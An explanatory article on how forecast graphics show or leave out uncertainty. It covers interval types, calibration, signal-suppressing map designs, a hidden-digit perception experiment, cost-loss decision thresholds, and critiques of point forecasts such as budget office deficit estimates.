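# Showing uncertainty in forecast graphics: what readers conclude when it is left out, and what helps them decide

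## What a forecast graphic can show and leave out

A forecast graphic is a chart or map of something that has not happened yet, such as tomorrow's temperature, the track of a hurricane, inflation over the next two years or the result of an election. Forecasting methods usually produce a range of possible outcomes, some more likely than others, and the designer has to decide how much of that range to show. Uncertainty visualisation, the study of how to draw this range and how readers interpret it, dates from the late 1980s, but most published charts still leave the range out.

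Electricity companies in fire-prone regions such as California sometimes cut the power when strong winds could bring trees into their lines. Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026), in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, built three experiments around that decision, with 50 miles per hour as the danger mark. Suppose the forecast peak for the next hour is 44 mph. A chart with only a single line, called an unhedged display, shows the wind rising to 44 and then dropping. The reader learns that the forecaster's best guess is under 50, but can't tell whether such forecasts are usually within 1 mph or off by 10. A hedged display could add a shaded band around the line, from 40 to 48 at the peak, with a note that the wind has an even chance of ending up inside it. A peak of 47 would then not be surprising, and if misses are as common above the band as below it, the wind will exceed 48 mph one time in four.

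Readers who see only the line may not take 44 as exact. Fygenson and colleagues cite earlier research in which people assumed some uncertainty of their own when a forecast showed none. These assumptions varied widely and often had little to do with the evidence, so two people looking at the same line may disagree considerably about how likely 50 is.

### The statistical terms

The 44 is a point forecast, a single value with no statement of how far off it may be. A point forecast is often a summary of a predictive distribution, which is the full set of possible outcomes with the probability the forecaster gives to each. Forecasters sometimes reduce this distribution to its mean or median, according to *Time Series based Ensemble Model Output Statistics for Temperature Forecasts Postprocessing* (2024). For the wind, assume the distribution is a bell curve centred on 44.

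The curve's width depends on its standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between an outcome and the mean (strictly, the square root of the average squared distance). Suppose it is 6 mph. In a bell curve, about 68% of outcomes lie within one standard deviation of the mean, here between 38 and 50 mph. About 16% lie below 38 and 16% above 50, so the chance of crossing the danger mark is about 16%. Readers couldn't work out that chance from the 44 alone.

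A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a single future outcome with a stated probability. The same wind forecast has a 50% interval of 40 to 48 and a 95% interval of 32 to 56.

A confidence interval is also a range, but it describes how precisely someone has estimated an average or another fixed quantity. Suppose a forecaster has records of 100 past hours with similar weather, and their peak winds average 44 mph with a standard deviation of 6. The uncertainty about the average is 6 divided by the square root of 100, or 0.6 mph, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42.8 to 45.2. With 10,000 hours on record, it would shrink to a tenth of that width. The prediction interval for the next hour would stay at roughly 32 to 56, because more records do not make the wind less variable. Published work uses the two names loosely. Fygenson and colleagues call their band a confidence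 interval, but it covers the middle half of a set of simulated wind speeds, which makes it a prediction interval as defined here.

These figures are of little use unless the forecaster is calibrated, meaning that outcomes occur as often as the forecasts imply. Over 200 hours with 50% intervals, about 100 peaks should fall inside; if only 60 do, the intervals are too narrow. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) recommends comparing actual with stated coverage in this way as a simple test. A fuller test records where each outcome fell in its predictive distribution. An outcome is recorded as 0.9 if the forecaster had given a 90% probability to something lower. Over many calibrated forecasts, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch in the middle, the distributions were too wide.

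A forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use to a grid operator, for example if the forecaster issues the same wide distribution, taken from the long-run record, every day. Statisticians therefore also want sharpness, meaning a narrow distribution, though *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) adds that a sharp forecast without calibration is not trustworthy. A point forecast, read literally, puts all the probability on 44, which makes it as sharp as a forecast can be and almost certain to be badly calibrated.

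### Ways of drawing the spread

Padilla, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Uncertainty Visualization*, sort the methods into two families. A designer can add marks that depict the distribution, or can change the look of marks already on the chart, for example by making them fainter or more blurred as the uncertainty grows. For the wind forecast the main options are these:

- An interval, or error bar, is a line with two ends, here at 32 and 56, and gives no hint of which values between them are likelier.
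- A shaded band carries the interval along a time axis, and a fan chart nests several such bands, darkest where the probability is highest.
- A density plot is a curve that stands higher over likelier values, so that a reader who wants the chance of more than 50 mph has to judge the area under its right-hand tail.
- A quantile dotplot replaces the curve with a small number of equally likely dots, say 20 worth 5% each, of which three would lie above 50.
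- Sampled outcomes are individual possible futures, either many lines on one chart or an animation called a hypothetical outcome plot, in which about one frame in six would show a wind above 50.
- Text can state the probability outright ("a 16% chance of more than 50 mph") or settle for a phrase such as "strong winds possible".

*A General Approach to Visualizing Uncertainty in Statistical Graphics* (2025) describes the interval as a standard way to show uncertainty. Uncertainty is harder to show on maps because position and colour already represent the places and their values, so mapmakers use greyer colours, blur or transparency.

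van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, arranged the possible expressions by how much detail they carry, whatever the medium. Their scale has nine steps. It starts with a full probability distribution and passes through summaries such as a 95% interval, rounded ranges, and fixed verbal categories (the UN climate panel defines "likely" as a probability of 66–100%) to a bare admission that one may be wrong. The last two steps are no mention of uncertainty and an explicit denial that there is any. An unhedged display belongs with "no mention". Its designer has not claimed that the wind will be 44 mph exactly, and has not told anyone otherwise.

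### Two purposes

People who want uncertainty in graphics want it for two different reasons, which took shape in different fields.

A forecast graphic can supply a decision input, a quantity that a choice depends on. *Graphical communication of uncertain quantities to non-technical people* (Ibrekk and Morgan, 1987) reports one of the earliest experiments. The researchers showed nine displays to well-educated people with little or no technical training and tested whether they could read off the probability that an uncertain quantity exceeds a given value or falls between two values. Different displays worked best for different tasks. A rusty knowledge of statistics did not help, and even people with a good basic knowledge did worse than the researchers would have liked. One display, the cumulative distribution function, plots for each value the probability of that value or less (84% at 50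 mph, in the wind example). When it was shown alone, some people badly misjudged the mean. Ibrekk and Morgan provisionally advised placing it directly above a density curve on the same scale and marking the mean on both.

*The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation Research* (Mason, Cook and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who will carry an umbrella only if the chance of rain is above 10%, but whose weather app gives only the predicted amount of rain. Even an accurate prediction of the amount doesn't give this person the probability they need to decide.

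The other purpose, preventing unjustified conclusions, has strong roots in cartography. In *Visualizing Uncertain Information*, MacEachren (1992) wrote about analysts who use geographic information systems, software that combines many layers of data into maps. He wrote that people tend to regard maps and computers as less fallible than the humans who rely on them, and that every added layer brings its own errors. His analysts were exploring the data without a specific question, such as the value of p(x > a), and might notice any pattern the map happened to contain. He therefore proposed judging a display by two kinds of error, seeing patterns that do not exist and missing patterns that do. MacEachren also drew on risk analysis, taking the word "uncertainty" from that field and citing a book that Morgan had co-written.

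A design that serves one purpose can hinder another. If a mapmaker fades each county towards grey as its estimate gets less reliable, someone scanning the map is less likely to see a trend in what may be chance variation, but an official who needs the figure for one grey county has more trouble reading it. In *Colour Blinded by the Noise*, Mason, Rogers and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have mostly tested whether people can read the uncertainty, and that such tests penalise designs made to hide doubtful patterns, an aim they call signal suppression. Mason and her co-authors went further in their 2024 review, arguing that a chart made for a decision, such as a map of the probability of exceeding 27 degrees, is an ordinary chart of a probability and should not count as uncertainty visualisation. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because they accept that such charts are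 useful, and people making the decision need the probability whatever the chart is called.

### Reading, concluding and choosing

"Does showing uncertainty help?" can mean three things: whether readers can extract the uncertainty, whether they draw sounder conclusions, and whether they choose better.

Readers can miss the uncertainty in a graphic even when it is shown. Padilla and colleagues describe an experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people saw temperature forecasts with 95% intervals and mistook the two ends for the day's high and low, even with a prominent key beside the chart. This is a deterministic misreading, in which the viewer takes a mark that shows uncertainty to show a definite value.

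Readers use the figures on a chart to draw conclusions about what is true or likely. Suppose the forecast for a second town is 46 mph, against 44 for the first. From those numbers alone, a reader might conclude that the second town will be windier. If each forecast has a standard deviation of 6 mph and the errors are unrelated, the chance of that is only about 59%. A reader could recite both intervals correctly and still be convinced that the second town will be windier.

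People who perceive a probability accurately do not necessarily act on it in the best way, a point that *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (2025) takes from earlier work by Jessica Hullman and others. In the power-cut task, Fygenson and colleagues paid participants 5 cents for each correct action, charged 2 cents for every shut-off and took away 10 cents when someone left the circuit on and the wind crossed 50. Shutting off the power earns more on average only when the chance of crossing is above 35%, so at 16% the power should stay on. In earlier experiments with a similar task, people played safer when they saw 95% intervals than when they saw 50% intervals, perhaps because they were checking whether the band crossed the line. In the wind example, the 95% band reaches 56, above the line at 50, while the 50% band stops at 48. Someone who checks only for a crossing would shut off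 the power with the 95% band and leave it on with the 50% band, though the forecast is the same. They would be right with the 50% band but may not have worked out a probability in either case, so good choices do not prove that people understood the uncertainty.

Much of the research tests only whether people can read a display. *In Pursuit of Error* (Hullman, Qiao and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 86 user studies and found that they tended to measure performance as accuracy rather than as the quality of decisions. A good result on such a test shows that people can read the display, which is necessary for many purposes but enough for only a few.

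### Doubts without numbers

The 16% chance of crossing 50 mph holds only if the forecaster's model of the wind is sound. The model may leave out something that matters, or the nearest weather station may be unreliable. Such doubts often aren't quantified, though they can be the larger part of the uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues give the example of a survey that counts migrants: a statistician can calculate the sampling error and print it as an interval, but the error from false answers or an unrepresentative sample is harder to calculate and possibly bigger. They distinguish direct uncertainty, about the number itself, from indirect uncertainty, about the quality of the evidence behind it. The usual displays cannot show an unquantified doubt because, as *MetaExplorer* (2023) explains, they need a distribution or a pair of bounds to draw.

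Readers respond when forecasters put such doubts into words. In their first experiment, Fygenson and colleagues gave 296 people wind charts with a 50% band and either no caption or a caption stating that expert forecasters had high or low confidence in the forecast. The high-confidence caption changed little. The low-confidence caption made people more likely to cut the power when 25% of the simulated winds crossed the mark, and less likely to do so at 50% and 75%. Some of this is reasonable. If low confidence means that the true distribution is wider than the chart shows, a 25% chance ought to move up towards 50% and a 75% chance down towards it. But widening the distribution doesn't change a 50% chance, and people were still less likely to cut the power at that level. Nobody can say how far they should have moved, because "low confidence" has no agreed size, and the researchers leave that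 question open. The second experiment added icons to the caption, and the third showed the forecasters' confidence on the band itself through colour, transparency or a blurred outline. Several of these designs had similar effects.

Mason, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation*, a revised version of the 2024 review, doubt that uncertainties involving credibility and judgement are too complex to quantify. Bayesian statisticians, who treat probability as a degree of belief, regularly put numbers on both, and layered models can represent uncertainty about the uncertainty. Quantifying these doubts is important for preventing unjustified conclusions, because a designer can make a pattern fade in proportion to a doubt only once someone has worked out how much that doubt changes the estimates. Until then, the designer can mention the doubt in a note beside the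 chart, but the pattern will look as strong as before.

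## A map without uncertainty: the argument that it shows patterns that may not exist

A choropleth map colours each region by the value of a statistic. In their 2024 review, Mason and colleagues drew two such maps from invented temperatures for the counties of Iowa. Each county had an estimated average daily high and a standard error, which is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true average. The estimates followed the formula 29 − 2 × |latitude − sin(2 × longitude)|, with both coordinates rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They peak at 29 degrees along a wavy line across the state and fall with distance north or south of it, so each map shows a warm wave.

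The researchers mapped the same temperatures twice, drawing each county's standard error at random from between 0 and 1 degree for one map and between 1 and 2 degrees for the other. A plain choropleth map shows only the estimates, so the two maps are identical. The wave accounts for most of the variation in the data when the errors are smaller, but when they are larger, the researchers say, the variance within each county exceeds the variance between all the counties, and the wave may be due to chance.

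A map that shows only estimates gives two counties the same colours whether their standard errors are small or large. Suppose one county has an estimate of 26 degrees and the other 28. If both standard errors are 0.5 and the errors are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 0.5² + 0.5², or about 0.7 degrees, so the gap of 2 degrees is 2.8 standard errors. If the counties really had the same average, a gap at least that large would occur about once in 200 comparisons. If both standard errors are 2, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 degrees and the same gap is only 0.7 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly half the time.

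The general case against leaving uncertainty out, which can be called the omission argument, rests on two premises:

1. The graphic looks the same whether the estimates are precise or noisy.
2. Readers take a pattern they can see as established.

If both are true, some readers will draw conclusions that the data do not justify, and they cannot tell this from the graphic. Mason and colleagues cite some researchers who liken leaving out uncertainty to fraud or lying.

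The first premise is true of a plain choropleth map because of how the map is made, but it isn't true of every graphic. In the 2026 revision of the review, Mason and colleagues added a chart of cars' fuel economy against their weight, with a fitted line sloping downwards. The line alone looks much the same whether it comes from many cars or few. Showing the individual cars as points gives readers some idea of how well the line fits, but designers often leave the points out, and then the premise holds.

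The harm from leaving out uncertainty also depends on which pattern the reader is looking for. Suppose 40 counties average 28 degrees and another 40 average 26, all with standard errors of 2. A pair with one county from each group still differs by 0.7 standard errors, as before. But if the errors are unrelated, the standard error of each group's average is 2 divided by the square root of 40, or 0.32 degrees, and the two averages are about 4.5 standard errors apart. Unrelated errors would also rarely produce a smooth wave of colour across the map. A false wave is more likely when neighbouring counties share their errors, for example because one forecasting model runs too warm over half the state. The Iowa maps are therefore a stronger argument against comparing a few counties than against believing in the wave.

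### Whether readers believe what they see

Research on weather forecasts gives some reason to doubt the second premise. Joslyn and Savelli (2010) found that people expected error even in a single-value forecast. Their respondents also roughly understood that forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach, and that forecasters predict some quantities better than others. *Communicating uncertainty in weather forecasts* (2008) reports that 95% of participants in a survey of the US public inferred some uncertainty from a single-value forecast. However, people have years of experience with wrong weather forecasts, and some readers of a point forecast of inflation saw little uncertainty in it.

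These surveys covered single numbers, but people also draw conclusions about patterns from a map. Someone who expects each county's figure to be a degree or two out may still trust the wave. *Trust Your Gut* (2025) compares how people and machines draw inferences from noisy charts, and says that people commonly use charts to reach general conclusions about whatever produced the data. It suggests that people's rules of thumb may sometimes be an advantage, whereas earlier research treated departures from ideal statistical reasoning as a problem. So we shouldn't assume that readers are simply credulous.

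The argument against leaving out uncertainty holds even if readers are sceptical, because they still can't tell how much doubt a particular map deserves. A reader has to doubt both Iowa maps equally, so a sceptic will dismiss the well-supported difference of 2.8 standard errors, and a trusting reader will accept the one of 0.7. Background knowledge of the kind Joslyn and Savelli found helps only where the noise varies with something readers already know about, such as how far ahead the forecast reaches.

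Hullman (2019), in *Why Authors Don’t Visualize Uncertainty*, put a similar idea into a formal model. She had surveyed chart makers about their reasons for leaving uncertainty out, and wanted an argument that did not depend on calling it a duty. She adapted the statistician Andrew Gelman's account of how analysts look at graphs, in which judging a pattern resembles a statistical test:

1. The viewer sees the data, y, and assumes some process that could have produced them.
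2. The viewer imagines other data, y_rep, that the same process might have produced. Formally these come from p(y_rep | y), the distribution of new data given the data on the chart, the assumed process and the viewer's prior beliefs.
3. The viewer judges how far the actual data depart from the imagined ones.
4. If the departure passes some personal threshold, the viewer concludes that the chart shows something real.

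Hullman does not suppose that anyone does this consciously or exactly, but the model is useful because it separates the assumptions a viewer has to supply. Someone looking at the Iowa map might imagine maps of a state where every county has the same temperature. If they assume that estimates are typically off by half a degree, none of the imagined maps looks like the real one. If they assume errors of 2 degrees, a gap like the one between the two counties above is unremarkable. The plain map gives them no reason to prefer either assumption.

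Her own example is a chart of Democrats' and Republicans' average scores in 2004 and 2014 on a survey of how consistent people's political attitudes were. Viewers who assume a small spread around each average will conclude that the parties moved, while viewers who assume a large one may not. Some may imagine more data like those from 2004, others may imagine more like those from 2014, and others may start from two parties that are both politically neutral. A second chart shows several countries' government debt from 2006 to 2012, with Ireland's rising steeply. How exceptional Ireland looks depends on whether viewers compare it with the other countries on the chart or with all of Europe. The chart maker could also change this impression by leaving out Greece.

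If the designer draws an interval around each 2004 average, viewers no longer have to guess the spread. Hullman concludes that showing uncertainty necessarily reduces viewers' freedom in judging a pattern, and so should make their interpretations vary less. She cautions that designers may draw whatever interval is easiest to calculate, which need not be the one behind their own judgement. If they also put intervals on the 2014 averages, viewers may no longer know which year is meant to be the standard of comparison. She also notes that many people misunderstand error bars.

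This last caution weakens the conclusion more than she allows. Her argument is about the information on the page, and she did not test it on readers. If most people mistake the ends of a temperature interval for the day's high and low, the interval may make their interpretations more alike without making them more accurate. Her model explains why readers have to guess when a display leaves out uncertainty, but not whether a particular display that includes it will improve their guesses.

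### Designs that make a doubtful pattern harder to see

Mason and colleagues want a map that does part of this judging by its appearance. They describe it as a kind of visual hypothesis test, after the statistical procedure for checking whether chance alone could easily have produced a pattern. A good display should meet three requirements:

1. It reinforces justified patterns, so that readers can be confident in them.
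2. It hides patterns that noise overwhelms.
3. It does both in proportion to how much confidence the pattern deserves.

Ordinary charts already do well on the first requirement. The researchers' preferred displays differ most from ordinary charts on the second, which gives the approach its name, signal suppression. The third distinguishes the approach from a conventional hypothesis test, which gives a yes-or-no answer. On a map that met all three, the Iowa wave would fade gradually as the standard errors grew.

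A bivariate map shows the estimate by hue (blue or yellow, say) and its error by saturation, the strength of the colour. The US Census Bureau first used such maps in the 1970s. When Mason and colleagues drew the Iowa data this way, the two maps finally looked different, but the wave was clear in both. In the version they drew for the 2026 revision, the wave was even easier to see with the larger errors. They explain that readers see the trend and the uncertainty as separate facts and can ignore the uncertainty.

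A value-suppressing uncertainty palette, which Correll, Moritz and Heer introduced in 2018, also combines an estimate with its error but uses fewer colours as the error grows. It might have eight colours for the most precise estimates, then four, then two, and a single grey for the least precise. Two counties at 26 and 28 degrees would have different colours if their errors were small and the same grey if they were large. The palette seemed to work on the Iowa data in the 2024 review, where the wave was visible with the smaller errors and practically gone with the larger ones.

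The 2026 revision repeats this apparent success, then explains that both maps were drawn from the same precise data and differ only in the scale of the palette. Mason and colleagues set the scale for the map with the visible wave from what they knew about the data. For the other map, they stretched it to fit the range of the data, as plotting software commonly does. A county with a standard error of 0.9 falls near the middle of a scale from 0 to 2 and keeps some colour. If the largest error in the data is 1 and the software makes that the top of the scale, the same county falls near the top and turns grey.

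Neither scale is wrong, because nothing in the palette relates the size of an error to the size of the differences it might obscure. An error of 0.9 degrees matters a great deal when counties differ by 1 degree and very little when they differ by 20. To set the scale sensibly, the designer must already know which pattern the map should hide, and someone exploring unfamiliar data doesn't.

Any method that gives each region a single colour also cannot always show both which regions differ clearly from zero and which differ clearly from each other. Mason and colleagues illustrate this with estimates from a regression, but it can also happen on a map of how far each county departs from its long-run average. Suppose one county is 1.5 degrees above average and another is 1.5 below, each with a standard error of 1. Conventional tests require a difference of about 2 standard errors, so neither county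 differs clearly from zero and both should have the colour that stands for zero. But the counties differ from each other by 3 degrees, which is 2.1 times the standard error of that difference, so they should also have different colours.

Pixel maps avoid this by dividing each county into small cells and colouring each cell according to a random draw from the county's distribution. With standard errors of 0.5, about 95% of the cells in the 26-degree county lie between 25 and 27 degrees, and those in the 28-degree county between 27 and 29, so the two counties look clearly different. With standard errors of 2, the ranges are 22 to 30 and 24 to 32. A random cell from the cooler county then has about a 24% chance of being warmer than a random cell from the warmer one, and the boundary between the counties is hard to see. The wave on the Iowa pixel maps was clear with the smaller errors and only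 just visible with the larger ones. Mason and colleagues expect readers to still be able to estimate a county's average, because people judge the average of a patch of colours fairly easily.

A transparency map uses the same random draws as a pixel map but lays them on top of one another. With 50 draws, each contributes a fiftieth of the county's colour, and they blend into a single shade. The shade gets muddier the more the draws differ. It may not match anything in the legend, which makes the map hard to use in practice. The map is still useful in an experiment, because it contains the same information as a pixel map and differs only in whether the reader sees the draws separately.

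### What most studies have measured

In the Iowa map demonstrations, the researchers looked at the results and described what they saw. Most published experiments can't settle whether the researchers were right, because those experiments test how well people read the uncertainty. According to Mason and colleagues, once an experimenter asks readers for the variance, or for the probability of exceeding some value, that quantity becomes what the readers are looking for and no longer interferes with anything.

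Mason and colleagues think such studies mostly confirm what researchers already knew about reading charts. People read a probability more accurately from text than from a picture. They also read it better from a position along a scale than from an area, as experiments on ordinary charts had shown by 1984. As an example of a test that penalises suppression, Mason and colleagues cite a study from 2000 whose authors advised against certain designs because people had more trouble reading values from them and were less confident in the result.

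*The impact of data reliability and semantic color congruence* reports a similar pattern. People who saw maps that marked how reliable the data were trusted them less, read them less accurately and felt less confident than people who saw maps without the markings. These results can't show whether the markings did harm. Mason and colleagues want confidence to drop most for the least reliable regions, and an equal drop everywhere would not achieve that.

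The criticism applies only to designs meant to suppress patterns that may not exist. If a display gives people information for a decision, such as the chance of rain for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, it is sensible to test how accurately they read it. Mason and colleagues also acknowledge Correll and Gleicher (2014) and Kale and colleagues (2018) as exceptions, because those studies asked people to identify a pattern that noise was obscuring. But in an earlier draft of the paper on the experiment described below, Mason and colleagues object that even studies like these often ask for a judgement, such as who will win an election, and that the answers then mix what people see with what they believe.

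### The hidden-digit experiment

To separate seeing from believing, Mason and colleagues borrowed the Ishihara test for colour blindness, in which a digit made of coloured dots is visible only to people with normal colour vision. In their version, statistical noise should hide the digit. Each picture, or plate, had about 1,000 circles, of which some 20% formed a digit and the rest the background. A circle stood for a region on a map, so it had a bell-shaped distribution with its own average and standard deviation. The researchers varied three things:

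- They set the distance between the average of the digit's circles and that of the background to 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. At 0 the plate had no digit to find.
- They set the standard deviation of each circle's distribution, the noise, to 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, the same for every circle on a plate.
- They coloured the circles as a plain choropleth, bivariate, value-suppressing, pixel or transparency map, with 50 draws per circle in the last two.

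All the combinations made 125 plates. Each circle's average also varied around its group's average with a standard deviation of 1, so even the plain plates looked mottled, like a real Ishihara test. The researchers recruited participants online, and 137 people completed the study and passed its attention checks. Most were under 36, and 87% had a tertiary education. Participants saw the plates in random order and either picked a digit from 0 to 9 or answered that no number was visible.

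The plates had no legend, place names or forecast, because the researchers wanted to keep prior beliefs out. The experiment therefore tests whether people can see a pattern, but not what they would conclude from a real forecast, where they might see a wave and not believe it.

The researchers tested whether people found the digit in the same conditions in which a statistical test would detect it. Scoring the maps by correct answers would have defeated the purpose, because the plain map never hides anything and would win. One of the two statistical tests they used, a t-test, compares the average of the digit's circles with that of the background, so it requires knowing which circles belong to which. The other, Moran's I, measures whether similar values cluster in space and doesn't require knowing the digit's outline. The t-test fits the way the researchers generated the data, while Moran's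 I is closer to the position of someone searching a plate for clusters.

Both tests need a definite value for every circle, so the researchers simulated 100 sets of values for each of the 250 datasets behind the plates. They then calculated each test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference. People reported a digit on about 3% of the plates that had none, so to make the comparison fair, the researchers set the tests to produce false alarms as often as participants did for each type of map.

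The table shows the effect of noise in each type of map, from the experiment and from *Appendix A — Supplementary Material for “Colour Blinded by the Noise”*, with the published coefficients converted into odds. Each figure shows how much one more step of noise multiplies the odds of a correct answer. For example, a figure of 0.50 means that odds of 4 to 1 (an 80% chance) fall to 2 to 1 (67%).

| Map type | Average over distances | Distance 1 | Distance 4 |
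|---|---|---|---|
| Plain choropleth | 1.20 | 0.97 | 1.46 |
| Bivariate | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Value-suppressing | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| Pixel | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Transparency | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

None of the figures for the plain and bivariate maps differs significantly from 1, the value that means no effect. Mason and colleagues conclude that a bivariate map is functionally identical to a plain one for hiding unsupported patterns. A non-significant result does not prove that the two maps are the same, but the estimate here is fairly precise. Its 95% confidence interval excludes a reduction in the odds of more than about 25% per step, whereas a pixel map halved them.

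The value-suppressing palette has by far the largest average effect, but most of it comes from the highest noise level, 5. At that level every plate was a single colour, so the digit could not be seen even at distances of 3 and 4, where the statistical tests still detected it. At distances of 1 and 2 the results resembled those of the tests, which the researchers attributed to coincidence. The palette did this badly even though the researchers had the unusual advantage of knowing the full range of the data when they set its scale.

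On pixel and transparency maps, people found the digit less often as the noise grew, roughly as the tests would require. The match was far from exact, though, because people missed too many digits when the noise was low and found too many when it was high. The match was better at larger distances, where people's success rate lay between the power of the t-test and that of Moran's I. The effect of noise did not differ significantly between the two maps. The researchers infer that suppression depends on drawing from the whole distribution, and that readers needn't see the draws separately.

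People also differed in skill, especially at a distance of 1. Some came close to the statistical tests and others did poorly throughout, so the researchers suggest that training might help. Participants' comments showed that some thought every plate had a number and guessed at the slightest hint of one, while others answered only when they could make out the whole shape. According to the supplement, people rarely spent more than a few seconds on a plate, and when unsure, they tended to add structure that was not there. They often mistook a 3, 6 or 9 for an 8, and a 5 for a 6, but seldom the reverse.

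Mason's doctoral thesis, *Visualising Uncertainty* (April 2026), lists the experiment as submitted to IEEE VIS, a visualisation conference. The August 2026 version of the paper includes thanks to anonymous reviewers but leaves the dates of acceptance and publication blank, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

The researchers tested only colour, and they note that a different palette or number of draws might change how visible the digits are. Smaller plates seemed to make the digits easier to see, and the font may have caused some of the confusion between digits. The researchers also used only bell-shaped distributions. They expect the maps to perform better relative to the statistical tests on messier data, because the tests lose accuracy when their assumptions fail.

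Giving all the circles on a plate the same noise may matter more. On a real map, some counties have reliable estimates and others don't, and a bivariate map is designed to show which are which. In the experiment, the bivariate map's saturation was uniform across each plate, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a map can break up a false pattern that depends on a few unreliable counties.

The experiment also provides too little evidence that leaving out uncertainty makes people see patterns that do not exist. The false-alarm rate was close to 3% for every type of map, and a little lower for pixel maps, so people found hardly any more imaginary digits on the plain map than on the others. A real digit was necessarily just as visible on the plain map at every level of noise, because the researchers added the noise around each circle's average and coloured the circle by the average itself.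 The Iowa maps work the same way. In real data, larger errors would also disturb the estimates, so a plain map would become more speckled and some weak patterns would disappear even though the designer had done nothing to hide them.

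## Road salting and other threshold decisions: uncertainty as an input

Signal suppression does little to help with the umbrella decision that Mason and colleagues described in 2024, where the threshold is a 10% chance of rain and the weather app gives only an amount. Suppose the predicted amount is 1 mm, averaged over the possible outcomes. That could mean drizzle is certain, or that there is a 5% chance of a 20 mm downpour and a 95% chance of no rain. The owner should take the umbrella only in the first case. A hedged figure, such as a range of 0 to 2 mm, would not help much because it shows that the day may stay dry but not whether the chance of rain is above 10%.

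Mason and colleagues argue that the chance of rain is an input to this kind of decision, just as weight is an input to a calculation of body mass index. The best chart for this purpose shows the probability as clearly as possible, following the ordinary rules of chart design.

The 2026 revision drops the umbrella example and makes the argument more general. Mason and colleagues now write that whether a quantity is signal or noise depends on what the reader wants to draw a conclusion about. A designer who plots a probability instead of a temperature has changed what the chart is about. The probability is also an estimate, and the new chart leaves out its error just as the old chart left out the temperature's.

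Their example suggests that the two purposes need not always conflict, because a map made for a decision can also make a doubtful pattern fainter. In the revision, they map each Iowa county's chance of exceeding 27 degrees, and the warm wave is clear when the standard errors are small and barely visible when they are large. With standard errors of 0.5, a county estimated at 28 degrees has a 98% chance of exceeding 27, and a county estimated at 26 has a 2% chance. With standard errors of 2, the chances are 69% and 31%, so the two counties' colours are more alike.

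### The cost-loss rule

The umbrella owner's 10% is a matter of taste, but in many decisions the threshold follows from the costs. Let C be the cost of protecting against an event, L the loss that protection would avoid, and p the probability of the event. Someone who protects pays C whatever happens. Someone who doesn't protect loses L with probability p, or pL on average. Protecting is cheaper on average when C is less than pL, which gives the cost-loss rule:

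protect when p > C/L.

Suppose a road manager can salt the roads for $1,000, and a freeze on unsalted roads causes $6,000 in damage. The ratio of cost to loss, C/L, is 1/6, so the manager should salt when the chance of frost is above about 17%. On two nights the forecast low is 34°F, but the standard deviation is 1 degree on the first night and 4 degrees on the second. Freezing, 32°F, is two standard deviations below the forecast on the first night and half a standard deviation below it on the second. If the distributions are bell curves, the chances of frost are about 2% and 31%, and the manager should salt only on the second night.

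A manager who sees only the two identical point forecasts has to treat both nights alike. Salting on both nights costs $2,000. Not salting costs an average of $137 on the first night and $1,851 on the second, or $1,988 in total. A manager who also knows the spread can salt only on the second night, which costs $1,137 on average, about $850 less than not salting on either night.

The rule minimises the average cost over many decisions, so a company that could not survive a single $6,000 loss has good reason to salt at lower probabilities. The rule covers only yes-or-no choices. Someone choosing a time, such as when to leave for a bus, needs to see more of the distribution than a single probability.

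### When a point forecast is enough

The manager needs the probability only if the spread varies from night to night. If the standard deviation were always 2 degrees, the chance of frost would rise above one in six when the forecast fell below about 33.9°F, so "salt if the forecast is under 34" would work almost perfectly. But the right cut-off is about 33.0°F when the standard deviation is 1 degree, and 35.9°F when it is 4.

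For some decisions the spread makes no difference to the best choice. Suppose a heating company plans its gas purchases for some temperature a, the actual temperature turns out to be Y, and the company's loss is the square of the gap between them. The average loss has two parts:

E[(Y − a)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − a)²

Here E means the average over the predictive distribution, and Var(Y) is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The choice of a doesn't affect the first part, but setting a equal to the mean reduces the second part to zero. The company should therefore plan for 34 on both nights, as if the forecast were certain. Economists call this certainty equivalence.

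The company still loses sixteen times as much on average on the second night, because the variance is 16 instead of 1. This may matter when it decides how much money to keep in reserve or whether to pay for a better forecast, but it needs only the mean to make its plan. Salting is different because the loss jumps at 32 degrees and a missed frost costs far more than an unnecessary load of salt.

### Incredible certitude

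Few policy decisions resemble the heating company's, but governments and their advisers often publish point forecasts for them. The economist Charles Manski calls a precise prediction "incredible certitude" when the assumptions behind it are too weak to support it. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2018) gives the example of the US Congressional Budget Office, which estimates how proposed laws would change the federal deficit. In March 2017 the office and a congressional tax committee estimated that a bill to repeal parts of Obamacare would cut deficits by $337 billion over ten years. They said that the figure was uncertain and that they had aimed for the middle of the possible outcomes, but they did not quantify the uncertainty.

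Suppose a member of Congress would support the bill only if it saved at least $200 billion. The member needs to know the chance that it will save less, but the published estimate of $337 billion is compatible with a chance of 1% or 40%. Manski cites the economist Alan Auerbach, who wrote about the similar task of estimating tax revenue that in many cases one could honestly report half the published figure or twice as much. Half of the bill's estimate is about $169 billion, well below the member's threshold.

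Manski proposes that the office publish a low and a high figure, for example with a 10% chance that the outcome falls below the low figure and a 10% chance that it exceeds the high one. The office could also draw a fan chart and still mark a point forecast within the range. The two figures alone might not answer the member's question. If the low figure were $250 billion, the member would know that the chance of saving less than $200 billion was under 10%, but if it were $150 billion, the member would know only that the chance was at least 10%. A full distribution would give the chance of falling below any threshold.

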